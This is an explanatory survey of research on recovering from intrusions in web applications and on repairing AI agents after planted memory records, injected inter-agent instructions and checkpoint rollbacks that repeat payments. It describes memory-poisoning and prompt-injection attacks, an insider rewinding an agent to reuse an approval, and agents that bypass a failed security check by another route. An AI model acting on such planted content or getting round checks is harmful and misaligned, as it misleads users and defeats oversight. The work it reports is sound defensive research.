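Retro needs a module in the Linux kernel. Warp changes the software that runs an application's code and the way it queries its database, and works best with an extension in every user's browser. A company with a working website may be unable to make such changes. *Sanare* (Matos, Pardal and Correia, 2021) points out that the source code may be unavailable or too complex to modify.

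Researchers in Lisbon tried two solutions to this problem. Shuttle, from 2015, moves the software changes to the cloud provider. Sanare leaves the existing software as it is and uses a neural network to work out which request caused which change to the data.

### Shuttle: recovery as part of a cloud platform

On some cloud platforms, the provider runs the web servers and databases, and customers supply only their application's code. In *Shuttle*, Nascimento and Correia propose that the provider also build recovery into the platform, so that one well-tested version serves every customer.

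During normal operation, a proxy logs each web request and stamps it with its arrival time. A modified database library logs which data items the request uses. Each database server also keeps an *operation list* for every item, with all its reads and writes in order. Customers don't have to change their applications, although a program that uses random numbers or the current time needs to get them from Shuttle so that a replay uses the same values.

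Shuttle takes regular database snapshots as checkpoints. A snapshot taken while a request is running could include only some of its changes. Shuttle avoids this by scheduling each snapshot in advance. If one is set for noon, requests that arrive before noon write to the old version of the data, even if they finish later, and requests that arrive after noon write to a new version.

Recovery then takes four steps:

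1. The customer removes the malicious requests from the log or patches the application, and replaces any compromised servers with clean ones.
2. Shuttle creates a *branch*, a second version of the database that starts from the last snapshot before the attack.
3. Extra rented machines replay the logged requests on the branch. Users keep working on the old version.
4. Shuttle holds back new requests while it replays those that arrived during the repair, then switches everyone to the branch.

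The customer can compare the old and new data before the switch, and can undo the recovery afterwards.

### Keeping replayed requests in order

Shuttle starts requests in their original order and lets two of them overlap only if they did so the first time. When requests overlap, Shuttle uses the operation lists to determine the order. Suppose a shop has 10 pumps in stock and two requests arrive together, one adding 5 to the stock count and the other doubling it. The result is 30 if the addition comes first and 25 if the doubling does. The operation list shows which came first, so Shuttle makes the other request wait.

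After a repair, a request may no longer use an item that it used originally, and the requests behind it in the list would wait forever. So when each request ends, Shuttle checks which items that request skipped and lets the next requests proceed. If two overlapping requests both use an item that neither used originally, the list has no order for them. The application's developers can resolve this conflict with a merging rule.

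Shuttle saves time by dividing the requests into independent *clusters* and replaying them in parallel. Nascimento and Correia tested this on a question-and-answer site they had written, using data from the Stack Exchange sites. Its 100,000 requests formed 6,992 clusters, one for each question. Had the order of questions with the same tag also counted as a dependency, the requests would have formed only 56 clusters. False dependencies like these slow the replay but do not delete anyone's work.

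If the customer can identify the malicious requests, Shuttle can also replay selectively, repeating only the tainted requests and any earlier ones needed to recreate the data they read. In one test, an intruder with a stolen password altered 48 answers, and the site handled another 38,620 requests in the ten days before anyone noticed. Selective replay repeated 52 requests with a suitable snapshot and 253 without one, while full replay would have repeated at least 38,620.

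Full replay is slower, but it can remove changes that never appeared in the log. In another test, the intruder used stolen credentials to change 2,000 items directly in the database. The snapshot predated these changes and the log did not contain them, so the replay did not recreate them. The customer only had to estimate when the attack began.

Nascimento and Correia report how many requests each recovery involved, but not how many false positives or false negatives remained. Shuttle's design can cause errors because it does not retry requests that originally failed, on the assumption that users dealt with the failure at the time. A legitimate order that failed because of the attack would therefore still be missing after recovery, whereas Retro can retry such actions.

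### Replay time and storage

The speed tests used six Amazon servers, ordinary rented machines in 2015, and replayed a million requests. Only 5% of these changed any data.

| | One request after another | In clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with no users on the site | 29 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Replay with users sending 400 requests a second | 49 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Part of that time when new requests had to wait | 18 minutes | 46 seconds |

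Using three application servers instead of one roughly halved the recovery time. In normal operation, Shuttle reduced the number of requests the site could handle by 12–14% and made responses 14–20% slower.

Shuttle used about 1.7 GB of storage for a million requests, or 10.7 GB if it also kept the pages it had sent to users. Nascimento and Correia estimate that a site with 20 million requests a day could keep three months of history for under $50 a month at 2015 prices if it didn't store those pages.

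Replay time is a tighter limit than storage. At the speed of the clustered test, a full replay of 14 days of activity on that site would take about 42 hours. The median detection time for espionage is 122 days, and replaying that much would take more than two weeks. More machines would shorten the replay, but users would be working with damaged data until it ended.

Shuttle also assumes that the attacker cannot reach its logs and snapshots. The paper mentions Code Spaces, a cloud-based service that closed after attackers deleted most of its data and backups.

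### Sanare: learning which request caused which change

Shuttle still requires a cloud provider to modify its platform. Sanare instead collects separate logs of web requests, database statements, file operations and calls to outside services. These logs don't show which request caused which statement, so a component called Matchare infers this with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples.

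To produce training examples, Sanare needs the administrator to list every type of request the application accepts. It sends these requests one at a time to a test copy of the application, with dummy programs in place of the outside services. Since no other requests are running, any operation in the logs must come from the current request. Sanare stores the request and each logged operation as a matching pair, and adds an equal number of pairs that do not match. It then trains one network for database statements, one for file operations and one for outside calls. It has to repeat the training whenever an update changes how requests affect the data.

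For each pair, the network receives details such as the request's address and inputs and the statement's table and values. It also receives the *Hamming distance* between each input and each value, which is the number of bits in which they differ. If a customer submits the comment "Pump arrived broken" and a statement stores that exact text, the distance is zero, which strongly suggests a match. The network scores each pair, and Sanare accepts pairs that score at least 0.7 as matches.

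When the administrator reports a malicious request, Sanare checks the operations logged in a short period around it:

from *t* − 2*s* to *t* + *r* + 2*s*

Here *t* is the time of the request, *s* is the difference between the servers' clocks, and *r* is the longest response time observed. For a request at 10:00:00, with clocks 0.1 seconds apart and a longest response of 3 seconds, Sanare checks everything from 9:59:59.8 to 10:00:03.2.

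Sanare then looks for later operations that depend on the matched ones, for example because they used the same database rows, and undoes them all without re-executing anything. If an attacker created a row and an employee later corrected it, the whole row disappears. A damaged file returns to its last version before the attack and loses any legitimate edits made since.

### What a wrong match does

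Matos and colleagues tested Sanare on the website program WordPress, the code-sharing program GitLab and the file-storage program ownCloud. *Precision* is the share of reported matches that were real, and *recall* is the share of real matches that Matchare found.

| Type of operation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Database statements | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| File operations | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Calls to outside services | 97.9% | 97.4% |

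A missed match leaves damage in place. If an attack changes a price and creates an administrator account, and Matchare misses the statement that created the account, the attacker can log in again. An extra match deletes legitimate work, such as an order that another customer placed in the same second. Sanare then also undoes anything that depended on that order.

These percentages would look worse on a busy site. Matchare trained on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, and if the test data had the same balance, the database figures mean it wrongly accepted about 2.8% of the non-matching pairs. Suppose a malicious request causes 10 statements while other people's requests cause 1,000 in the same few seconds. Matchare would find nearly all of the 10 but also accept about 28 of the others, so roughly three quarters of the statements it selected for removal would be legitimate.

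Tests by Peng and colleagues, who built Ancora, found a similar drop in precision. They ran Sanare on ordinary requests to several web applications, with different numbers of simultaneous connections. The table shows the averages:

| Connections | Database precision | Database recall | File precision | File recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 84% |
| 50 | 42% | 81% | 30% | 77% |
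| 150 | 34% | 80% | 29% | 86% |

Sanare correctly matched none of the malicious operations in 17 attacks, even with only one connection. Peng and colleagues explain that the network had not been trained on such requests, and that the attacks made the applications behave in ways that normal requests did not. These results come from a competing team, but the weakness follows from the training method, because an attacker may send requests other than those an administrator expects the application to receive.

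Sanare's recovery tests did not cover this problem, because Matos and colleagues picked ordinary requests at random and labelled them malicious. Undoing one took between 1.8 seconds on WordPress and 6 seconds on ownCloud, and the time grew in proportion to the number of requests. Sanare reduced the applications' throughput by 12–17%, and its logs used 17–29 GB per million requests.

Ancora traces statements through their network connections instead of guessing, but it needs a small addition to the web framework, the general-purpose software that developers build an application on. It also assumes that the database handles each connection separately, which may not be true if another program manages the connections. Ancora recovered about 111 database operations a second. At that rate, a million would take around two and a half hours.

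### Ultraverse: replaying the calculation as well as the result

Ancora replays logged database statements unchanged, so it can restore incorrect values. Suppose Alice has $200 and an attacker transfers $50 out of her account. Alice then sends Bob $30. The bank's application reads her balance of $150, subtracts $30 and tells the database to set the balance to $120. If a recovery system removes the attacker's transfer and replays that statement, Alice still has $120 instead of $170, because the application did the subtraction and the database log contains only the result.

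*Ultraverse* (Ko, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) solves this by having developers write the application's logic as procedures that run in the database. The log then records the whole procedure, and a replay repeats the subtraction with the correct balance. This makes the repair more accurate, but developers have to rewrite an existing application to use it, as the researchers did for Invoice Ninja, an open-source invoicing program. The other half of Ultraverse, which decides what to replay, works with an unmodified database.

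Ultraverse does not replay a transaction if it uses different columns from the attack, or if its rows have no connection to the affected ones. For example, it can skip the transactions of a user who never exchanged money with anyone the attack affected. Transactions that use different columns can run in parallel.

Ultraverse also uses an equivalence check on whole tables. It calculates a fingerprint for each table by adding up the fingerprints of its rows:

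table fingerprint = (sum of row fingerprints) mod 2²⁵⁶

When a row changes, Ultraverse subtracts the old row's fingerprint from the table's fingerprint and adds the new row's, so it never has to reread the table. Suppose an attacker changes Alice's delivery address and she later enters a new one. If no other data changed, the replayed table matches the original history again after her edit, and the replay can stop there.

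Ko and colleagues compared Ultraverse with MariaDB, an ordinary database, on a rented server with eight virtual processors. MariaDB started from a backup and replayed every later transaction that changed data, one after another. Ultraverse was 10.5 to 693.3 times faster. The table shows three of the workloads, each with a history of a billion transactions:

| Workload | MariaDB | Ultraverse |
|---|---|---|
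| Wholesale supplier (TPC-C) | 84.6 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Airline bookings (SEATS) | 135.6 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Invoice Ninja | 120.2 hours | 0.3 hours |

The speed-up depends mainly on how well the data divides into separate groups. The wholesale test had only ten warehouses, so Ultraverse could skip about 90% of the queries. With a database 100 times larger, it was 107 times faster. All these speed-ups are relative to a full replay, so they don't show whether Ultraverse is faster than a selective system such as Warp. Its record-keeping added 0.6% to 9.5% overhead during normal operation.

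Like Warp, Ultraverse normally repeats users' recorded choices, but a developer can write a rule that changes them. If repair reduces Alice's starting balance to $50, the rule could send $50 instead of letting her recorded $100 payment fail. Someone has to identify the malicious transaction or request before repair can begin.

### Use outside the laboratory

The published tests of Shuttle, Sanare, Ultraverse and Ancora all used simulated traffic on test servers, and none of the four papers reports use by a working business. In 2025, Peng and colleagues wrote that commercial products typically restore the whole system from a snapshot, which discards everything users have done since. According to Ko and colleagues, most developers who need a more selective repair write compensating transactions by hand, and mistakes in these have caused serious problems at large financial institutions.

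One part of the method, keeping old versions of files, is already in everyday use. Matos and colleagues note that Microsoft OneDrive, a file-storage service, keeps up to 500 versions of each file by default.

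## Repairing an AI agent's memory after a false or planted record

Many language-model agents have a memory, which stores text records outside the model and keeps them from one session to the next. It may hold a user's preferences, summaries of past work or the results of earlier searches. When a new request arrives, the surrounding program retrieves the records that seem relevant and adds them to the model's context. A false record, whether planted by an attacker or written by the agent in error, can therefore mislead the agent long after the session that created it.

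Deleting the false record is often not enough, because the agent may already have used it to write other records. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems in *MemoryDojo* and found that planted content spread into later records in all of them. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted source records in six existing systems, corrected them or made them outdated. Afterwards, 70% to 94% of the affected items were still available to the agent.

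Agents rarely clean up such damage themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 29, an agent or a checking tool noticed a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one. Restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

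### From a false record to a corrected answer

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes *dependency-guided rollback repair*, which combines taint tracking with re-execution. The method starts from a failed run and a list of false memory records, and works in five stages.

Suppose the small firm's agent prepares quotations. In an earlier session, an attacker planted the record "Pumps cost $10 and arrive in two weeks." An older record, which the agent saved from the supplier's catalogue, also gives a delivery time of two weeks. A customer now asks for 20 pumps. The agent retrieves both records, concludes that the pumps cost $200 and arrive in two weeks, and decides it doesn't need to look up the price. It sends the quotation and saves the note "Quoted $200 for 20 pumps."

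The repair program builds a dependency graph of the user's messages, the memory records and every step the agent took, including claims, plans, tool calls, answers and changes to memory. The links come from the action history. Whenever the model makes a claim or a plan, it has to list the records and results it relied on. If something in the context influenced the model but the model didn't list it, the graph has no link for it.

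**Tracing the damage.** The program follows the links forward from the false record and marks the steps they reach, rather than every later step. In the example, it marks the two claims, the decision not to look up the price, the quotation and the note.

An affected claim or plan remains if it also cites at least one source that is neither false nor affected. The user's message does not count as such a source, because it prompts a step without confirming anything. For example, the delivery claim remains because it also cites the catalogue record, but the $200 total is removed because it cites only the planted record. A claim that remains still cannot support another affected claim, since two affected claims could otherwise justify each other.

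**Planning the repair.** The program uses fixed rules to decide what happens to each item. It deletes false records and can *quarantine* records derived from them, keeping them for investigators but hiding them from the agent. It invalidates unsupported steps, selects the ones that could affect the final answer to be run again, and leaves everything else in place.

| Item | Sources | Repair |
|---|---|---|
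| Planted record | – | delete |
| "Delivery takes two weeks" | planted record, catalogue record | preserve |
| "20 pumps cost $200" | planted record | invalidate and re-execute |
| Decision not to look up the price | planted record | invalidate and re-execute |
| Quotation | both claims | re-execute |

**Re-executing selected steps.** The agent repeats the selected steps in their original order, using the repaired memory and the preserved results. The repaired memory no longer contains a price, so the agent looks one up in the price list and quotes $2,000 with delivery in two weeks.

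The support check is deliberately lenient. If a travel plan sets both a destination and a budget, one clean source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, even if the budget came from a false record. Retro would rerun the affected step to see whether its result changed, while this check only uses the citations.

The quarantine rule also has a gap. The program quarantines an unsupported record only if it contains a detail, such as a number or date, that appears in the false record but in no clean one. The planted record contained $10, but the agent's note contains $200, so the note would stay in memory.

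### Who identifies the false record

Wang and colleagues leave the diagnosis to a separate detector, and their tests give every method the correct list of false records. One way to produce such a list is *MemAudit*, by Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026). After a harmful answer, it removes each retrieved record in turn, runs the request again and calculates:

influence of a record = harm with the record − harm without it

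This can fail when several planted records support the same false conclusion, since removing one leaves the others in place. MemAudit therefore also looks for records that contradict others on the same subject. In tests with the model GPT-4o where planted records made up 15–20% of the memory, removing the records MemAudit ranked most suspicious cut the attack's success rate from 70% to zero on one task and from 83% to zero on another. MemAudit worked less well when planted records were more common.

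Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to find false records before the agent acts. Their system, *StateWise*, removes or changes one record at a time to see which ones affect the agent's proposed action. It then checks those records against the current files and settings, or asks the developer. In 150 coding tasks, corrupting one record reduced the share of correct outcomes from 80.7% to 38.7%. With StateWise, the share rose to 93.3%, higher than with correct memory alone, probably because StateWise also checks the new action before allowing it.

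### What the repair tests measured

Wang and colleagues built 150 test cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Each contained at least one of four kinds of fault: a corrupted record, an old record that should have been replaced, a record about a different user, or an inaccurate summary. They kept only cases where the fault changed the final answer and affected at least one other step or record.

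The table gives the results with GPT-4o. An answer counted as correct if it contained all the expected facts and none of the false ones. For those cases, the researchers then gave the repaired memory to a fresh agent and repeated the last request to see whether the error returned.

| Method | Correct answer | Error returned | Legitimate records kept | Steps re-executed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
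| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 6.1% | 4.0 |
| Delete the affected run's retrieved records | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 6.1% | 4.1 |
| Adapted version of MemAudit | 32.0% | 29.2% | 98.0% | 5.1% | 10.4 |
| Trace the run back to one root cause | 60.7% | 34.1% | 99.7% | 9.1% | 4.7 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 21.7% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 12.3% | 5.7 |

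Doing nothing gave no correct answers. Dependency-guided repair gave the most, and it used about 40% fewer model calls than letting a language model plan the repair. In one shopping case, a false record listed a store's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended another store at $66.95. Dependency-guided repair found the cheaper store by rerunning the price comparison, while all the other methods failed.

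The perfect score for legitimate records is less impressive than it looks, because the program quarantined none of the 143 saved records that derived from false ones. It judged 141 of them to have independent support. The repair therefore consisted mainly of deleting the listed records and repeating the steps that had written them. Zhao and colleagues' system, MemoRepair, is much stricter. It withdraws everything derived from a bad record and puts into use only replacements that pass a test. This left no affected items in use when the dependency records were complete, but the system could replace only 5% to 45% of the items it tried to repair, depending on the test.

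The researchers didn't measure how many legitimate steps survived. The closest figure is a score for claims, which combines the share of invalidated claims that were affected with the share of affected claims that the repair invalidated. Dependency-guided repair scored 0.57 out of 1, compared with 0.95 for the language model's plans. Turning off the support check raised the share of correct answers to 88.0%, but the repair then kept 98.6% of legitimate records and needed 14% more model calls.

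The returning errors are a more serious weakness. If only answers that were correct and stayed correct are counted, dependency-guided repair succeeded in about 63% of cases and the language model's plans in about 68%. With two newer models, dependency-guided repair was about level with the model's plans on this measure for Gemini-3.6-Flash and well ahead for Qwen3.6-27B. Each figure comes from a single run.

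Most of the returning errors involved old records that should have been replaced. The error came back in 78% of the repaired cases of this kind. Suppose a traveller switches from economy to business class, but the agent fails to save the change. Deleting the old preference leaves no record of the new one. The agent can still answer correctly from the conversation, but a new agent that has only the memory can't. This probably explains why re-executing nearly everything reduced the overall rate of returning errors to 7.1%, though it took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7.

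In a second test, the researchers adapted 50 cases from recorded agent sessions, most with several corrupted records. Dependency-guided repair corrected 68% of the answers, compared with 54% for the next-best method.

Both tests corrupted the agent's records but left it a way to find the correct information again. If a false record came from a planted email, repeating the step that saved it might save the same falsehood unless someone removed the email.

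### REVISE: when a dependency is missing

*REVISE*, by Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses dependencies similarly, but to handle changes that users make while an agent is working. If the user changes the budget for a trip, REVISE finds every step that read the budget and everything that depended on those steps. It stops the affected steps that are running, holds back those that have not started, and reruns whatever the revised task still needs. It keeps the results of all other steps. Before releasing any result, it checks whether a newer change has made that result outdated.

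REVISE's software records which data fields each step reads, so it doesn't rely on the model to list its sources. The records include fields that only determined which step came next. If they are incomplete, REVISE re-executes everything from the earliest possible conflict or restarts the whole task. A missing link therefore makes recovery slower, whereas in dependency-guided repair it can leave a false negative.

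In all 15,939 test runs, REVISE produced the same result as a full restart. In two agent applications, it made 41–56% fewer model calls than a full restart, and 31–44% fewer than re-executing everything after the first conflict. The savings depend on the task having separate branches. Qi and colleagues examined 20 real revisions from coding sessions, and only six seemed to leave an independent branch of work untouched. REVISE also needs information about what changed, so someone would still need to find a planted record first.

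### Clean-room regeneration: rebuilding from trusted sources

Another approach is to restart with an empty context and admit only information the system can verify. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this *clean-room* method. In its main example, a planning agent tells a coding agent how to write a program, and an attacker adds an instruction to send the results to an unauthorised address. The coding agent needs the legitimate part of the message, so discarding the whole message could make the task impossible.

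1. The system lists the permitted effects, such as which files the program may use, based only on the user's task, a store of trusted facts and the local policy. The message cannot add to this list.
2. It checks the finished program and rejects it if it does anything else.
3. After a rejection, it discards the message, the program and anything it recorded as derived from them.
4. It looks up each factual claim from the message in the trusted store. If the claim matches, the trusted version enters the new context.
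5. The coding agent writes a new program, which must pass the same check.

Retrying with the attacker's message and the rejected program still in the context succeeded only 0% to 8.5% of the time. When the coding agent didn't need the message, starting again from the user's task worked slightly better than the clean-room method for two of the three models. When the agent did need the message, the clean-room method succeeded more often than discarding the message in every test. The largest gain was from 18.5% to 63% and the smallest from 28.5% to 30.5%.

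This method doesn't need a complete dependency graph, because it leaves out anything it cannot verify. But it can lose more legitimate work. For example, it would keep the pump agent's delivery claim only if the trusted store contained the supplier's delivery time.

Re-reading the sources can also take fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than repairing memory. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared the two approaches using hospital records and two small models. One test withdrew a record naming a drug that another valid record also listed. Repairing only the affected memory kept the drug on the patient's list in 18 of 20 cases with each model, while re-reading the current records kept it in 18 cases with one model and 19 with the other. Across the main tests, repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as re-reading, including those used to build the memory. With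 longer records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens in total than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but re-reading only the relevant sources still used the fewest.

### Effects outside the agent's records

Wang and colleagues say their method repairs only the agent's own memory and record of its work. It can correct the quotation there, but the customer still has the one for $200. Re-execution can also cause new effects, such as sending a second email. The researchers therefore require any tool with outside effects to be resettable, be safe to run twice or have a compensating action.

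*MemTX*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), includes tool calls in the dependency graph. When someone retracts a false belief, MemTX also revokes the beliefs derived from it and quarantines summaries that used it. For each tool call that relied on the belief, it logs either that a compensating action is due or that an irreversible effect has occurred. It does not carry out compensating actions itself, and it misses unrecorded dependencies.

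## Rolling back an AI agent whose tool calls reached outside services

A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then asks a receipt service to confirm the payment, but Bob controls that service and returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework that runs the agent restores it from a checkpoint saved just before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it makes up a new reference number and sends the money again. Bob now has $1,000, and he can crash the agent again for another $500.

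*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show the limits of checkpoints for agents. A checkpoint restores the agent's state but not the bank's records.

### Why the bank pays twice

Payment services prevent accidental repeat payments by having the customer's program attach a unique reference number to each request and ignoring any request whose number they have already seen. This works for ordinary programs, which retry with an identical request, but a language model writes the request anew each time. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change what it writes, even with its randomness set to zero. If the reference number changes, the payment service receives two requests that both look legitimate in its records.

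Zheng and colleagues tested checkpoint restores on a simulated bank, using the coding agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint made a second payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. They also collected users' reports about 12 agent frameworks. All 12 had problems such as repeated emails or charges, and none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

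An insider can exploit the same weakness. Suppose a manager gives a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the agent deletes the data, an employee rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

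The proposed solution, ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible effects, and restoring the agent does not rewind this log. When a restored agent makes a tool call, a second language model compares the call with the log. If only incidental details differ, such as the reference number or time, the agent gets the bank's original reply and no money moves. If the amount or the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier entry and requires the agent to start an explicitly separate branch of work. The researchers have not built ACRFence yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be tricked.

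*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) suggests a method that needs no second model. The framework would derive the reference number from the task's identifier, and after a crash it would reuse the model's logged outputs instead of running the model again. The repeated request would then carry the original number, and the bank's normal protection would work. This suits crashes better than deliberate rewinds, where the user wants the agent to do something different.

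Sometimes the agent can't tell whether its first attempt succeeded. After a time-out, a payment may have failed or gone through, or it may still be in progress. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chooses its next step based on evidence of what happened. The planner could certify a safe completion in 28 of 37 test cases, but so could each of the three methods it was compared with.

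### Which effects can be undone

How to recover depends on what the tool call did. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use the example of an agent that books a holiday:

| Step | If the trip falls through | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a flight | the agent cancels the hold and gets a full refund | reversible |
| Reserve a hotel | the agent cancels and pays a fee | can be compensated, at a cost |
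| Send a confirmation email | the recipient keeps the email | neither |

Even a full refund doesn't undo every effect of the hold. The airline and other customers can see the hold while it lasts, and someone else may have missed the last seat because of it.

A recovery system can delay an agent's external actions, such as sending an email, until it has checked the task, or it can allow them immediately and compensate if something goes wrong.

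### Atomix: holding back what cannot be undone

Atomix combines the two strategies. It lets reversible actions go ahead and holds back irreversible ones:

1. An adapter, a short piece of code for each tool, intercepts every call. It records which data the call uses and what kind of effect it has.
2. Reservations go through at once, because the agent needs the real confirmations. The email waits in the adapter, and the agent receives a message that it is in the queue.
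3. When the agent has finished a group of actions that belong together, the framework closes the group, which Atomix treats as a transaction.
4. If all went well, Atomix commits the transaction, which sends the email and makes the reservations final. If a step failed, it cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

Several agents may be working on the same booking, so Atomix also checks the order of their work. It numbers the transactions and commits a transaction *T* only if

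frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or changed

Here *e*(*T*) is the number of transaction *T*. The frontier of a resource reaches a given number only when every transaction with a lower number that uses the resource has finished. Suppose transaction 7 is cancelling a booking and transaction 8 is due to change the booking's dates. Transaction 8 has to wait for 7. If 7 then changes data that 8 has already read, 8 aborts and retries.

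Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on customer-service tasks for an online shop, using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a time-out or a lost reply. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving stray or duplicate effects. Restoring a checkpoint and retrying completed 16, and the other methods completed two at most.

Atomix and checkpoints differed in a test of irreversible effects. In 500 trials, an agent prepared an email, but a later step failed or the plan changed, so the email should not have gone out.

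| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool misclassified | 300 |

Two other methods that hold emails back also sent no unwanted emails, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. All the methods sent the 500 emails they should have.

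Atomix relies on people to classify tools correctly. As the last row of the table shows, it doesn't hold back an email that someone has labelled as reversible. It also cannot release two irreversible effects at the same moment, so if it sends a payment and the email that should follow fails, it can only report what went out.

### Cordon: checking the whole task before anything leaves

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back all of an agent's outside effects and its changes to local files. The agent works on a private copy of the files, which the paper calls shadow state, and its messages and other outward actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to derive each new one. When the task ends, it checks the file changes, the outbox and this record together.

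Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message for a team chat. Each step is normal, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon's record links the message to the logs, so Cordon can stop the message before it is sent. If the check fails, Cordon discards the private copy and everything in the outbox.

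In a test of 45 risky tasks using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the unprotected agent caused a forbidden effect in every task. Methods based on existing defences, such as filters on outgoing text, prevented 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45, which is less surprising given that the rules it enforces also define what counts as a violation in such tests. Cordon did not reduce the success rate on two sets of ordinary tasks.

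In 15 trials of staged mistakes in local files, Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. An ordinary reset in Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, left new files behind, and the task could not continue in any trial. With an added clean-up command, the task could continue in 12 trials.

Approvals added more time than rollback did. When the tester approved every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Rejecting the actions brought the average down to 23.6 seconds, because tasks ended early.

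*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar rule to data analysis by requiring each round of an agent's work to pass a check before later rounds can build on it.

Holding back an agent's external actions until the whole task has been checked does not work when the task depends on a reply, however good the check is. An agent that emails a supplier for a price cannot finish its quotation until the supplier answers, which cannot happen until the email is sent. Such a task has to be split into stages, with a check before each message, which loses part of the benefit of judging the task as a whole.

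### Robust Agent Compensation: an undo step for every tool

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lets every tool call take effect immediately and logs it. For each tool, RAC needs the name of another tool that undoes its effect, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and where to find the undo tool's inputs, such as the booking reference. A developer can supply these pairs, or the tool's maker can include them in its description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to work them out.

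When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, it uses the log to undo all the completed calls, starting with the latest. It then adds a report to the agent's context, so the agent has a record of what happened. In the payment to Bob, the restored agent had no record of its earlier attempt.

Looking for another route can itself cause harm. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when a security check failed, agents sometimes completed the task by a route that skipped it.

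Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent and with SagaLLM, a system that plans the whole task and its compensating actions in advance. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. On a set of customer-service tasks, the success rates were:

| Type of customer service | Ordinary agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 98% | 100% |
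| Telecom | 45% | 100% | 99% |

In these tests, an agent can also succeed by handing the customer over to a person without leaving unwanted changes. That explains SagaLLM's telecom score. SagaLLM fully completed only 2% of the telecom tasks, compared with 99% for RAC.

In the hardest test, which comes closest to a real rollback, an agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so the agent must cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC managed this in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. The ordinary agent failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. With the more capable GPT-5.4, all the methods failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to establish a success rate, but the result shows that a more capable model doesn't necessarily make recovery reliable.

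Planning in advance had a different weakness, which appeared when SagaLLM was tested on permanent machine breakdowns without its usual limits. The system kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped.

If RAC finds no way to undo a call, it assumes that the call had no side effects. The researchers chose this rule because many harmless tools, such as one that prints text, have no tool that reverses them. But sending an email can't be reversed either, so RAC would treat a wrong email as if it had done nothing. RAC also always undoes the whole task. WSO2, the software company where most of the researchers work, adds that RAC doesn't account for cancellation fees.

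### Planarian: restoring files and remote data together

An agent often changes local files and remote data in the same task. If a user restores only the files, a local report may no longer match the database it describes. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a *statepoint*, a checkpoint that covers both. It contains a copy of the agent's files and running programs, and a marker in the log of its remote calls. To roll back, Planarian undoes the remote calls made since the marker, in reverse order, and then restores the files and programs from the copy. The agent keeps its context and receives a description of the restored state.

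Most services offer no undo function, so Planarian prepares one before each change. Suppose an agent sets the price of a pump to $10 in a database. Planarian's proxy, which sits between the agent and the database, rewrites the request to do three things in one transaction:

1. Save the row that still shows $100.
2. Change the price to $10.
3. Record which rows the change affected.

A rollback then writes the $100 back. If the agent had added a row, the rollback would delete it.

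Planarian rejects any request it cannot make reversible. This is safer than assuming the request is harmless, as RAC does, but it would also stop the agent from sending any email. The prototype handles only database commands, and each further service would need its own undo rules.

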